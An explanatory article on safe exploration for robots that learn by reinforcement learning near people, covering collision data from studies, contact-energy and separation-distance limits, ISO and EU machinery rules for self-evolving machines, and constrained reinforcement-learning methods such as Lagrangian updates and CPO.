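# Safe exploration for robots that learn in spaces shared with people

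## Why would a robot learn by making mistakes near people?

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learn by trial and error without letting the errors do serious harm. In robotics the errors are physical movements, and the harm can be anything from a bent gripper to a crushed hand. The robot learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for what happens, and gradually shifts towards whatever scored well, without being shown the right action. A program can learn a board game this way by losing many games without hurting anyone, but an arm learning to reach past somebody's elbow could injure that person when it makes a mistake.

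### An arm, a table and a person

A robot arm on a worktable may have to reach a target without hitting a person working at the same table. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) describes a simulation of almost exactly this task and gives numerical values for the standard terms.

The *state* is the situation at one moment: the angle and speed of each of the arm's six joints, the position of its tip, the target, and the positions of the person's head and wrists relative to the tip. An *action* is one command, here a set of joint angles for the arm to move toward. The program issues a command every fifth of a second, and no joint may turn more than 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) per command. The *reward* is −1 for every step on which the arm has not reached the target and 0 when it has, so quick arrivals score best.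 The *policy* is the rule, here a small neural network, that turns a state into an action. An *episode* is one attempt, which ends on success, on a collision, or after 100 steps (about 20 seconds). Before the next episode, a *reset* returns the arm to its starting position and restarts the simulated person. A simulator does this automatically, but on a real table somebody may have to walk up to the robot and reset it.

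Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number just below 1 (0.99 here), makes later rewards count slightly less. Nothing in that expression mentions the person. The person's safety enters only if a developer writes it into the reward or adds it from outside.

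### Where the bad movements come from

The network starts with random weights, so its first commands have no useful relation to the task. It also has to keep varying its behaviour, since it can find a better action only by trying something other than its current favourite. That is *exploration*, and in robot learning it usually amounts to random noise on the commands. In the algorithm that Thumm and Althoff used, a common one called soft actor-critic, the action is

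$$a_t=\tanh\big(\mu(s_t)+\sigma(s_t)\,\varepsilon_t\big).$$

Here $\mu$ is the policy's current estimate of the best action in state $s_t$, $\sigma$ sets how widely actions vary around it, and $\varepsilon_t$ is a new random draw at each step. The tanh keeps the result within the permitted range. Early in training, $\mu$ carries no information, so the arm moves more or less at random. Thumm and Althoff didn't use the network for the first 5,000 steps and chose actions at random instead, which on a real arm would mean about 17 minutes of aimless movement.

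López and Cruz (2026), in *Fade to... Red?*, drove a simulated arm with noise alone for 100 episodes of 50 steps. When each random draw was independent of the one before, the gripper's maximum distance from its starting point averaged 24.5 cm per episode. When successive draws were strongly correlated, so that the arm kept drifting the same way for a while, the average rose to 61.4 cm and the abruptness of the commands fell 19-fold. Independent noise makes real robots shake and wears out their motors, and *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) rules it out for practical purposes on one tendon-driven robot. Smoother, correlated noise spares the hardware but widens the area in which the arm might come into contact with someone.

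A penalty for collisions, usually the first safeguard developers think of, is applied only after the arm has touched the person, so it changes only what the policy does next time. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023), in *A human-centered safe robot reinforcement learning framework with interactive behaviors*, point out that a robot learning without a model of its surroundings cannot avoid a destructive action until it has tried that action or a similar one. Such a robot may become more careful around a person's right wrist after hitting the left one, but it still has to hit something first to learn this.

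With random targets, Thumm and Althoff's unprotected learner struck the person in about 20% of episodes, or roughly 1,200 collisions over 6,000 episodes of training. Many of these may have been harmless, since the count ignores limits on how hard an arm may touch a person. In a harder version, where the person stood on the shortest path to the target, the learner collided in nearly every episode of the first half of training and in about a quarter of episodes later on. It never learned to go around the person, and adding a large penalty for collisions did not help.

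A developer can penalise near misses so that a robot can start learning to avoid people before it hits one. In *Incremental Residual Reinforcement Learning Toward Real-World Learning for Social Navigation* (Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2026), a pavement robot gains 1 point for reaching its goal, loses 0.25 for a collision, and loses a smaller amount for coming within 20 cm of a pedestrian, which rises as it gets closer. But this near-miss penalty reaches only 0.025 just before contact, and the robot still has to enter somebody's personal space to learn about it.

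Robots also make unsafe mistakes when they learn on real hardware. In *SLAC*, Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín (2025) trained a wheeled two-armed robot on four tasks that involved wiping a whiteboard and sweeping rubbish off a table. Using an existing method that learns from scratch on the robot, it broke the safety limits between 6 and 22 times per task in 50 minutes, and by the end it had not succeeded at any of the tasks.

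### Why not practise somewhere else?

The natural reply is that the robot should make its mistakes in a simulator, or in an empty room, and meet people only when it has finished. What stands in the way is the *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between a policy's behaviour in simulation and its behaviour on the physical robot. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate the cause from the effect. They use "reality gap" for the mismatch between the simulated world and the real one, and measure what it does to a given policy as a performance gap,

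$$G(\pi)=\big|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\big|.$$

$G$ can stay small even when the simulator is wrong in many respects, provided the policy tolerates the errors. But $G$ can miss safety problems because $J$ includes only what the reward measures. A policy that reaches its goal as often in reality as in simulation, but passes closer to people on the way, may show no gap.

People are among the hardest things to simulate. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, developers usually represent them as simplified figures with preset movements and basic reactions, and a policy may learn to exploit errors in those reactions. Thumm and Althoff simulated a person using a single recording of someone walking up to a table and using a wrench, with small variations in position and starting time. The figure did not react to the robot and sometimes walked straight into the arm after it had stopped,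 which a real worker would mostly avoid. Better animation only partly solves the problem. *HRIBench* (2026), a simulated test of human-robot collaboration, has far more varied human motion but still comes with a warning against treating it as a real-world safety evaluation.

Simulators also still handle some objects badly, and Hu and colleagues list sponges, marker ink and poured water among them. The clearest example comes from *Into My Arms* (2026), which describes a robot that lifts a person from a bed into a wheelchair. In the simulator the wheelchair was fixed to the floor, and some policies learned to push hard against it while lowering the person. A real wheelchair would have tipped over. The developers fixed this in the simulator by making the simulated wheelchair larger than the real one, so that the robot kept clear of it. The example counts in favour of simulation as much as against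 it, but the fix depended on the developers noticing the problem.

Local habits also differ. Nagahisa and colleagues trained their robot for 100,000 simulated episodes among pedestrians who made way for it, then tested it on a real floor with two people who paid it no attention. It collided in 18 of 30 trials. Much of this was due to the change in pedestrian behaviour rather than the move from simulation to reality, since the robot also collided in 44% of trials with inattentive virtual pedestrians. After 100 more episodes of learning on site, collisions with real people fell to 12 in 30 trials. The drop is encouraging, but thirty trials are too few to rule out luck, and a 40% collision rate is still far too high for use on a pavement.

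Conditions also change after installation. Joints loosen, batteries age, and customers bring in objects that were not in the training set.

A robot can do some of its learning in an empty room, where the friction and the motors are real. That may be enough for skills that have nothing to do with people, but the robot can't practice there with people. *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) describes a four-legged robot at Google that learned two styles of walking without falling, because a second policy took over whenever it began to topple. It fell four times while learning a third skill, balancing on two legs, which it had begun learning in simulation. After each episode, it walked back to its starting place by itself.

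### How much can a robot learn elsewhere?

Robots can learn quite a lot in simulation, more than the previous paragraphs may suggest. Simulators can run thousands of robots at once, and Aljalbout and colleagues credit them with four-legged robots that cross rough terrain, robotic assembly, and racing drones that beat human champions. Robots can even practise, to some extent, for human unpredictability. *Stranger Danger!* (2024) describes a navigation policy trained among simulated pedestrians who deviated systematically from their expected behaviour. With changes to the network and the reward as well, the policy had 82% fewer collisions than the one it started from, and some of its cautious behaviour carried over to a physical robot. *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026) builds its simulator from online footage of real pedestrians. Its policy succeeded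 in 92.6% of new episodes, but these took place in the same simulator, so they are little evidence of how it would perform on a real street.

Yang's robot was trained directly in the real world, so *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Safe Control with Force Sensing* (2025) goes too far in calling such training infeasible, for safety among other reasons. The claim is harder to dismiss when people are within reach. Nagahisa and colleagues argue for learning in the real world, but they found long sessions with real pedestrians impractical, and they ran the 100 learning episodes on a real floor with virtual pedestrians.

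Hu and colleagues' robot first learned a repertoire of reasonably safe movements in a crude simulator, and only then learned each task on the hardware. It succeeded in 7 to 9 of 10 trials per task, with 0 to 4 safety violations during learning. Policies that came straight from simulation had 0 to 4 successes. This suggests that a robot can learn most of its skill away from people, so the best argument for learning near them is that it still has to adjust to particular people in a particular place.

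### Sorting the evidence

Results in this field come from three settings, and they are easy to confuse:

- *Simulated people*: both robot and person are software, and a collision is an entry in a log.
- *A real robot without people*: a mistake can break the robot or the furniture, but nobody is within reach while the policy is in control.
- *A real robot with people*: a mistake can injure someone.

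The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2024) grades work on a six-level scale from simulation-only to commercial product. The scale measures maturity well, but a method can reach most of the levels without a person ever standing next to the robot. It also helps to record where a method was trained separately from where it was tested, because the two often differ.

| Work | Where the policy learned | Where the test took place |
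|---|---|---|
| Thumm and Althoff | Simulated person | Simulated person |
| Hu and colleagues | Simulation, then a real robot without people | Real robot without people |
| Yang | Real robot without people (one skill began in simulation) | Real robot without people |
| Nagahisa and colleagues | Simulation, then a real robot among virtual pedestrians | Real robot, with virtual and then real pedestrians |

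Virtual pedestrians around a real robot belong with "a real robot without people", since nobody can get hurt.

When a robot learns matters as much as where it learns. *Training time* is when a policy's own experience is still changing it, and *deployment time* is when the robot uses the policy for its task. Traditionally, the two are separate. Robots work with a fixed policy and record what happens, and engineers later retrain it and send out a new version. The developers of the office waste-sorting fleet in Herzog, Rao and colleagues (2023), *Deep RL at Scale*, did much the same about once a week.

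Learning during operation merges the training period with the working period. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) updated a shared policy while 16 two-armed robots kept restocking groceries and making tea. The policy reached an average success rate of 95%. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) does something similar with 96 robots, training the policy to imitate the fleet's own successful runs. Human operators mark each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene. Success at packing phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. Both fleets started from policies that had already learned from human demonstrations, so neither began with random movements.

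When a robot is retrained later, engineers can test each version of its policy before anyone meets it. Nagahisa and colleagues' robot updates its policy on its own computer at every time step while it learns, so no one can test a version that lasts only a fraction of a second. Later retraining does not guarantee gentle behaviour, though, because a robot that randomly varies its actions to collect better data still exposes people to exploration.

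### Four places to step in

Developers disagree about where in this loop to add protection. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), an article by researchers who favour making every action safe, argues that limits built into the learning process tend to slow it down and still allow violations. *Trial without Error* (2017) held that, for robots and programs learning without a model, only a person ready to intervene could prevent every catastrophe at that time. Most work in the field takes one of four approaches.

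Constrained reinforcement learning changes the training objective. The developer assigns a *cost* whenever the robot breaks a stated safety limit, keeps it separate from the reward, and trains the robot to get the highest reward it can while its expected cost stays at or below a set threshold.

In shielding, a checker outside the policy, called the *shield*, examines each movement and blocks or replaces any it cannot show to be safe.

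A human supervisor watches the robot and stops it or takes over the controls when an attempt is going wrong. Often the same person also does the resets.

In a safety curriculum, the robot starts training with strong protection or little danger, and the developer removes the protection or adds danger in planned stages as the robot improves.

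## What counts as an unacceptable mistake near a person?

Engineers set limits on quantities that a robot's computer can check many times a second: how far away the person is, how fast the robot is moving, and how much energy it would bring to a collision. They use these limits because "do not hurt anyone" is too vague an instruction for a machine, and no sensor on a robot measures pain. When the robot breaks a limit, researchers count a *constraint violation*, whether or not anyone was hurt. The hard part is choosing limits that correspond to real injuries, and most of the work on that comes from factories.

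### Keeping away or touching gently

Factories have two main approaches. In *speed and separation monitoring*, the robot stops before a person can reach it. In *power and force limiting*, the robot may touch someone while still moving, provided the contact stays below limits for pain and injury. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, also lists hand guiding, but a robot arm isn't exploring while a person steers it.

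A common way to keep people and robots apart is a light curtain, which stops the robot as soon as someone crosses it. The curtain's distance from the robot depends mainly on how long the robot takes to stop. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, assume that no part of a person approaches faster than 1.6 m/s, a figure they take from an international standard. Suppose the sensors and computer need 0.1 seconds to notice the person and order a stop, and the arm, moving at 1 m/s, then brakes evenly to a standstill in 0.3 seconds. If $v_h$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the person and the robot, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the reaction and braking times, the smallest safe distance is

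$$d = v_h(t_1+t_2) + v_r t_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}v_r t_2 = 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.89\ \text{m}.$$

A real installation needs extra distance for sensor errors. Most of the 0.89 m is the distance the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes. If the same arm moves at 0.25 m/s, it brakes in 0.075 seconds and the total falls to about 0.31 m, so a robot that slows down as people approach can let them come much closer.

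Thumm and colleagues calculated a fixed stopping zone of 1.17 m around the base of their robot arm. When they simulated this zone with recordings of people working at the same table, the arm completed only about 7% of its planned movement. Tracking the person continuously can reduce the required gap between robot and person to about 20 cm. But a robot that hands someone a tool has to come closer than that, so engineers have to decide how hard it may touch the person.

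### Hitting and clamping

What counts as an unacceptable mistake depends on whether the person can move out of the way. In an *unconstrained* contact, the robot pushes a free hand or arm aside. In a *constrained* contact, or clamping, the robot traps the hand or arm against a table, a wall or another part of the robot.

Contacts also have two phases. In the *transient* phase, the first half-second, the danger is the peak force of the impact. In the *quasi-static* phase that follows, the robot keeps pressing. This hardly matters if a person's hand is free to move away, but a trapped hand stays under load until the robot lets go, so the steady force must stay below the pain threshold. A robot can limit the steady force by sensing the contact and backing off. That reaction comes too late to reduce the initial peak, so the robot must already be moving gently enough when it makes contact.

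"Gently enough" can be expressed as kinetic energy,

$$E=\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{2E_{\max}}{m}}.$$

Here $m$ is the *effective mass*, the mass that a person would feel behind the contact. It varies with the arm's posture and the point that hits. It was 4.26 kg at the contact point in one of Thumm and colleagues' tests. Their limit for a blunt contact with the hand is 0.49 joules, so the highest allowed speed for that mass is $\sqrt{2\times0.49/4.26}\approx0.48$ m/s, about a third of walking pace. The table applies the same calculation to some of their other limits.

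| Contact | Energy limit (J) | Highest speed at 4.26 kg (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt, chest | 1.6 | 0.87 |
| Blunt, lower arm | 1.3 | 0.78 |
| Blunt, hand | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Blunt, face | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Edge, hand free to move | 0.375 | 0.42 |
| Edge, any of these body parts clamped | 0.02 | 0.10 |

An exploring robot can easily exceed these speeds. The joint speed limit in Thumm and Althoff's simulation works out at 2 radians per second, at which a gripper half a metre from the joint travels at 1 m/s. With an effective mass of 4.26 kg, the gripper has about 2.1 joules of kinetic energy, more than four times the limit for a blunt blow to the hand and over 100 times the limit for clamping with an edge.

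The calculation deliberately overestimates the energy transferred in free contacts by assuming that the person absorbs all of the robot's energy. A free hand has an effective mass of about 0.6 kg and moves away before it absorbs that much.

The limits are given to two decimal places, but they are less certain than that. Those for blunt contact come from the ISO standard for industrial robots. Experimenters have mostly studied blunt clamping by asking volunteers when it began to hurt, and their results vary widely. The limits for sharp tools come from separate experiments on skin damage, and Thumm and colleagues had to assume that human skin behaves like the skin of an animal's dew claw. Mixing the two kinds of evidence gives some odd results. The limit for a wedge striking a free hand, for example, is 2 joules, four times the limit for a blunt object, probably because the wedge limit is based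 on broken skin and the blunt limit on pain.

Another weakness of the ISO method is that it estimates the robot's effective mass as half its total mass. Thumm and colleagues cite work showing that this is wrong and that engineers should calculate the effective mass for each posture.

They also object to a simpler rule in the standard's final draft, which treats any contact as safe while the robot moves slower than 0.25 m/s. They argue that heavy robots can exceed the force limits even at that speed, and that the rule makes sense only for blunt shapes. The numbers above support this. At 0.25 m/s, an effective mass of 4.26 kg carries 0.13 joules, which is well within the limit for a hand, slightly over the limit for a face, and more than six times the limit for clamping with an edge. An arm with an effective mass above about 16 kg would exceed even the blunt limit for a hand.

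The two approaches also work together. Thumm and colleagues treat a movement as safe if, at every moment $t$,

$$\mathcal{O}^{h}(t)\cap\mathcal{O}^{r}(t)=\varnothing \quad\text{or}\quad T^{r}(t)\le T_{\max}.$$

$\mathcal{O}^{h}$ and $\mathcal{O}^{r}$ are the regions of space that the person and the robot could occupy at that moment, $T^{r}$ is the most kinetic energy the robot could bring to a contact, and $T_{\max}$ is the limit for that body part and type of contact. The condition holds if the robot cannot touch the person or if any contact would stay within that limit. This is precise enough for a computer to check, and Thumm and colleagues built a shield based on it.

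### What the limits leave out

Like most people who work on contact limits, Thumm and colleagues assume that nobody gets hurt by moving into the robot. But if someone walks at 1.6 m/s into an arm coming toward them at 0.23 m/s, the speed that the face limit allows, they collide at 1.83 m/s, about eight times that limit. A robot that learns to take shortcuts through a walkway makes such collisions more likely, and a limit on the robot's own energy does nothing to discourage the shortcuts. This weakens the case for leaving these collisions out, which is that people can also hurt themselves by walking into a cupboard.

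An arm bolted to a table is usually safe once it stops, but a two-legged robot that loses power falls over. If a 60 kg robot's centre of mass drops by half a metre, the fall releases about 290 joules, around 180 times the limit for a blunt blow to the chest, although only part of that energy would reach a person underneath. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) describes Digit 5, a humanoid that stops or sits down when somebody comes too close. Its predecessors had to work behind barriers. The article still calls legged robots less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar wheeled robots.

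What the robot is holding also matters. A slow arm can scald someone with a pan of soup without exceeding any energy limit. If the robot is holding a knife, the limit for clamping drops from 0.49 joules for a blunt gripper on a hand to 0.02 joules for an edge.

A robot can also frighten people while staying within limits on distance and energy. If it swings towards someone's face and stops 20 cm away, the person may jump backwards into something else. People who have been startled a few times may stop wanting to work there.

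Body size and frailty matter too. A gripper at the height of an adult's chest may be level with a child's face, where the limit for a blunt impact is 0.11 joules instead of the 1.6 allowed at the chest. Contact that a healthy worker would barely notice may injure a frail person, and a light push may make them lose their balance.

### One point for entering a zone

Researchers who train robots usually measure safety much more crudely. In a typical simulated benchmark, a robot crosses a floor with danger zones and incurs a cost of 1 for every step inside one. If the zone stands for a person, brushing a sleeve counts the same as a blow to the face, and resting a hand on someone for ten steps counts ten times as much as one violent impact.

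A cost based on contact energy would come closer to the factory limits. For example, a developer could charge

$$c_t=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{T^{r}(t)}{T_{\max}}-1\right)$$

whenever the robot touches a person. At 1 m/s and 4.26 kg, a blunt blow to the hand would then cost about 3.3 and clamping with an edge about 106. The price is a more detailed simulator, which has to know which body part the robot touched, with what, and whether the person could move away.

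Even with a well-chosen cost, a policy that keeps its *expected* cost within budget can have a few episodes that go badly wrong, whereas a factory limit applies to every contact.

Violation counts are hard to compare between experiments because the definitions of a violation differ. A policy with no violations under a loose definition may be more dangerous than one with dozens under a strict definition. Neither Thumm and Althoff's collision counts nor Hu and colleagues' counts of safety violations are estimates of injuries.

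### Which standards apply?

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) revised ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, in February 2025. Part 1 deals with the robot and Part 2 with the workplace and equipment around it. Part 2 now includes most of ISO/TS 15066, an older document on robots that work alongside people, and covers both protective approaches. Its annex on separation distances is *normative*, so anyone who claims to follow the standard must apply it. The annex on contact limits is only *informative*, so its figures are guidance. CEN, the European standards body, has given its members until March 2027 to withdraw national standards that conflict with Part 2.

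The revised text avoids the term "collaborative robot" because, according to ISO, engineers can only verify a whole application as collaborative. An application includes the workpieces and the task program as well as the arm. Passing tests with a soft gripper therefore does not show that an arm would pass them with a screwdriver, and a robot that learns a new task may end up in an application that nobody has assessed.

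Many of the gaps described above lie outside the standard's scope. ISO excludes places open to the public or to anyone other than working adults, as well as dangerous loads such as molten metal and acids. Part 2 doesn't cover the driving of a mobile base that carries a robot arm, which would leave out part of what Hu and colleagues' wheeled robot does. Part 1 also excludes handling, lifting or transporting people, so it doesn't cover the robot that moves patients from bed to wheelchair.

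ISO has a separate standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, first published in 2014, and refers readers to it for mobile robots outside industry. For robots that balance, ISO is preparing ISO 25785-1, which was still a committee draft in June 2026. The draft covers legged and wheeled machines that may become unstable without power, but only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it will give little direct help to anyone testing a learning humanoid in a home. ISO plans a second part on how to install and use these machines. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

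### When the machine keeps learning

Manufacturers in the European Union may choose whether to follow a standard, but they must obey the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It has specific rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and allows for a learning phase.

Before selling such a machine, the manufacturer has to assess the foreseeable hazards that could arise as its behaviour evolves in the intended way. The control system must keep the machine within a defined task and movement space, and it must always be possible to correct the machine. The manufacturer also sets the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.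 These requirements seem to let a robot learn to keep further away from people, but not to shorten its stopping distance because the last hundred episodes went well.

The Regulation also covers human supervision. Manufacturers may use an emergency stop only as a backup to other protection, so having a colleague ready to press it isn't enough. They also have to avoid monitoring that demands long concentration, which many robot training sessions require. Where people share a space with a machine, manufacturers have to consider psychological stress as well as dangerous contact, so startle counts, though the Regulation sets no numerical limit for it.

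When learning changes a certified robot, the legal consequences depend partly on whether the manufacturer planned the change. European Union law defines a *substantial modification* as an unplanned physical or digital change that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and requires new protective measures. According to the law's preamble, whoever makes such a change must have the machine's conformity assessed again. Learning that the manufacturer foresaw and assessed would not normally count as a substantial modification. A customer who retrains the robot for a job the manufacturer never considered could be making one, and would then take on the manufacturer's duties.

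A stricter procedure, with an outside assessor, applies when a self-evolving system that uses machine learning performs a *safety function*, a protective function whose failure could increase the risk. This could include a network that determines whether a person is close enough to require a stop, but would not normally include one that selects where to put a box. The lawmakers' reasons in the preamble include such systems' opacity and dependence on data.

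The rules are less clear for software that has stopped learning. Intertek (2025), a certification company, argues that most machine-learning components will probably face the enhanced requirements, including reinforcement-learning policies that developers have "frozen" after training. But the preamble exempts software that is incapable of learning or evolving and only executes programmed automatic functions. A frozen policy can no longer learn, but its functions arguably aren't "programmed", since nobody wrote its behaviour line by line. Intertek sells assessments, so it has a commercial interest in a broad reading, though that doesn't make the reading wrong. The European Commission's guide may settle the matter, but IBF Solutions describes the chapters released so far as drafts that may still change.

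The EU has also changed how the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, applies to machines. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, in force since 27 July 2026, the Commission must add the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to the machinery rules, with effect by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers can use standards adopted under the AI Act to show that they comply. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects to the change because workers can die when AI meant to protect them fails. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) presents it as a reorganisation of duties and notes that the basic safety requirements apply fully in the meantime. Much in both accounts depends on text that the Commission has yet to write.

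Much of this does not apply in the laboratory. The Machinery Regulation exempts machines specially built for research and temporary laboratory use, an exemption that probably covers many of the robots in papers on robot learning. Employers still have to protect their staff, but an experiment may be legal even if it uses a robot that no company could legally sell.

For a company that wants to sell a learning robot, these rules favour a fixed safety function that is separate from the learned policy. If the safety case rests on tests of the policy, each update weakens it, because the tests were run on an earlier version of the network. A fixed limiter avoids this problem because it is designed for the worst command the policy could give. If it reliably keeps the arm below 0.10 m/s whenever clamping with an edge is possible, the limit holds whether the policy is well trained or still choosing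 actions at random. An assessor can examine the limiter once, and the developer can keep changing the policy.

A limiter that can't distinguish a free hand from a trapped one has to treat every hand as trapped, which makes the arm slow. At 0.10 m/s, the arm moves only 2 cm in each fifth-of-a-second command and takes five seconds to cover half a metre, which slows both the learning and the work.

A fixed limit also depends on assumptions that may stop holding as the robot learns. The robot may discover a posture with a higher effective mass, or a route close to a wall where it could trap someone. If it learns to pick up a metal ruler, a limiter set for a blunt gripper would allow 0.48 m/s near a hand, when the correct limit for clamping is 0.10 m/s. The limiter therefore has to account for the robot's posture, surroundings and load, or the manufacturer has to restrict which postures, routes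 and objects the robot may learn to use.

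## Can safety limits be written into what the robot learns?

Constrained reinforcement learning tries to train the policy to choose safe movements, whereas a fixed limiter corrects the policy's commands after it has chosen them. Unless a developer also adds a limiter, the commands go to the motors uncorrected, and the robot keeps to the limits only as well as it has learned them.

### A budget for cost

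The formal setting is a *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, the rewards and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. The constrained version adds a cost $c_t$ at every step and a budget $d$, and training looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\ J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d,\qquad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big].$$

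$J_R$ is the expected total reward and $J_C$ is the expected total cost. A robot can have several costs, each with its own budget. In *Learning Fast, Tool-aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave a six-jointed arm four costs. The arm incurs a cost of 1 at each step in which its body collides with something, its tip moves faster than 0.5 m/s, or a joint exceeds 80% of its speed limit. When the tool is not supposed to touch anything, the arm also incurs a cost of 1 if a corner of the box around the tool comes within 2.5 cm of an obstacle.

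A developer could instead multiply the cost by a fixed weight and subtract it from the reward, but would then have to find the right weight. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) tried several weights on a simulated humanoid learning to squat. With a well-chosen weight, the penalty worked about as well as their constrained method, but the right weight depended heavily on the task and they saw no way to know it beforehand. A budget is easier to set because "at most 25 unsafe steps per episode" means the same thing whatever the scale of the reward.

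### Putting a price on violations

The most common way to train within a budget is the Lagrangian method, which folds the limit into a single expression:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much each unit of cost lowers $L$. Suppose that, for each policy, an opponent picks the $\lambda \ge 0$ that makes $L$ as small as possible. If the policy is over budget, the bracket is positive, so raising $\lambda$ lowers $L$ without limit. If the policy is within budget, the opponent's best choice is $\lambda=0$, which gives $L=J_R$. The policy that scores best against this opponent is therefore the best policy within the budget.

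In practice, the training program alternates between the two sides. It improves the policy at the current price, then moves $\lambda$ a small step in the direction that lowers $L$. The slope of $L$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $-(J_C-d)$, so a step of size $\eta$ gives

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_C-d)\big).$$

If the penalty weight starts at zero, the budget is 25, $\eta$ is 0.01 and the latest episodes have an average cost of 60, the update raises the weight by $0.01\times(60-25)=0.35$. Each unit of cost now counts like the loss of 0.35 units of reward. If the next batch averages 50, the weight rises by another 0.25, to 0.60. It starts to fall only once the average drops below 25.

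Because $\lambda$ is a running total of past excesses, it responds late to a problem and stays high after the problem has gone. Costs can then swing above and below the budget, and Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe both the swings and the violations as common in practice. PID-Lagrangian, which Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel introduced in 2020, damps the swings with a formula from industrial control:

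$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\ K_P\,e+K_I\textstyle\sum e+K_D\,\Delta\big).$$

Here $e$ is the current excess $J_C-d$, $\sum e$ is the accumulated excess, $\Delta$ is the latest rise in cost, and the three $K$s are weights the developer sets. The ordinary method has only the middle term. The first term reacts immediately and vanishes when the excess does. The third raises the penalty as soon as costs start to rise. All three still depend on costs the robot has already incurred.

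Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, applies the safety limit directly at each update instead of slowly adjusting a penalty. It considers only policies that behave much like the current one and, of those it predicts will stay within the limit, chooses the one with the highest predicted reward. If no similar policy qualifies, it takes a recovery step that ignores reward and only tries to bring the policy back within the limit. The predictions are approximations based on the current policy's experience, so an update can still break the limit.

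### Why robots break the limits while learning

In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI released Safety Gym with their paper *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It was the first standard set of simulated tasks with danger zones for this kind of training, and its successor, Safety Gymnasium, is still widely used. The paper proposed judging safety during training by the *cost rate*, the total cost divided by the total number of steps. According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024), many benchmarks have focused on the cost of the finished policy, which gives little information about what happened during training.

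Eckel and colleagues measured safety both during training and in the final policies. They trained five constrained methods on three Safety Gymnasium tasks, with a cost budget of 25, and averaged three runs of 10 million steps for each combination of method and task. The lowest cost rate during training was 0.01, for CPO on a task with a goal and hazards, which still means about 100,000 unsafe steps per run. Training also didn't reliably produce safe policies. Of the 15 combinations, 12 ended over budget, the worst with an average cost of 369. CPO met the budget on two tasks and TRPO-Lagrangian on one. All the runs were in simulation, and training with this many unsafe steps would be unacceptable next to a person.

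As with a simple penalty for collisions, the robot learns where the limit is by crossing it. Many of these methods predict future cost with a second network, the cost critic, which is trained on the costs the robot has already incurred. The critic has no examples at the start and gets few new ones as violations become rare. If a robot hits someone in one episode out of 1,000, a batch of 20 episodes has a 98% chance of containing no collisions. The measured cost is then zero, the Lagrangian method lowers the penalty on collisions, and the policy may drift back towards the behaviour that caused them.

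The delay in the multiplier also matters more on a real robot than in a simulator. Suppose the robot will change its behaviour only when $\lambda$ reaches 2. With an excess of 35 and $\eta=0.01$, that takes six updates. If each update needs 20,000 steps, a typical number in simulation, an arm that receives five commands a second would keep exceeding the safety limit for over six hours before its behaviour changed.

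### What an average budget allows

If a robot completes 39 episodes without a violation and spends all 1,000 steps of the fortieth in a danger zone, its average cost is 25 per episode, which is within a budget of 25.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, object to positive budgets altogether where any collision is unacceptable. A budget suits things like battery use, they argue, but there is no acceptable amount of catastrophic failure. They put the limit on every state the robot visits and require that

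$$\Pr\big[\text{there is a step } t \text{ with } c_t>0\big]=0.$$

Since costs cannot be negative, this means setting $d=0$, which causes problems for the older methods. $J_C-d$ is then never negative, so a Lagrangian multiplier can rise but never fall. A low starting value may allow unsafe behaviour for a long time, and a high one may make the robot too cautious to do the task. CPO takes recovery steps much of the time, which can teach a robot to avoid a place because it has not yet learned to behave safely there. For example, an arm might stop reaching towards a shared shelf instead of learning to reach slowly.

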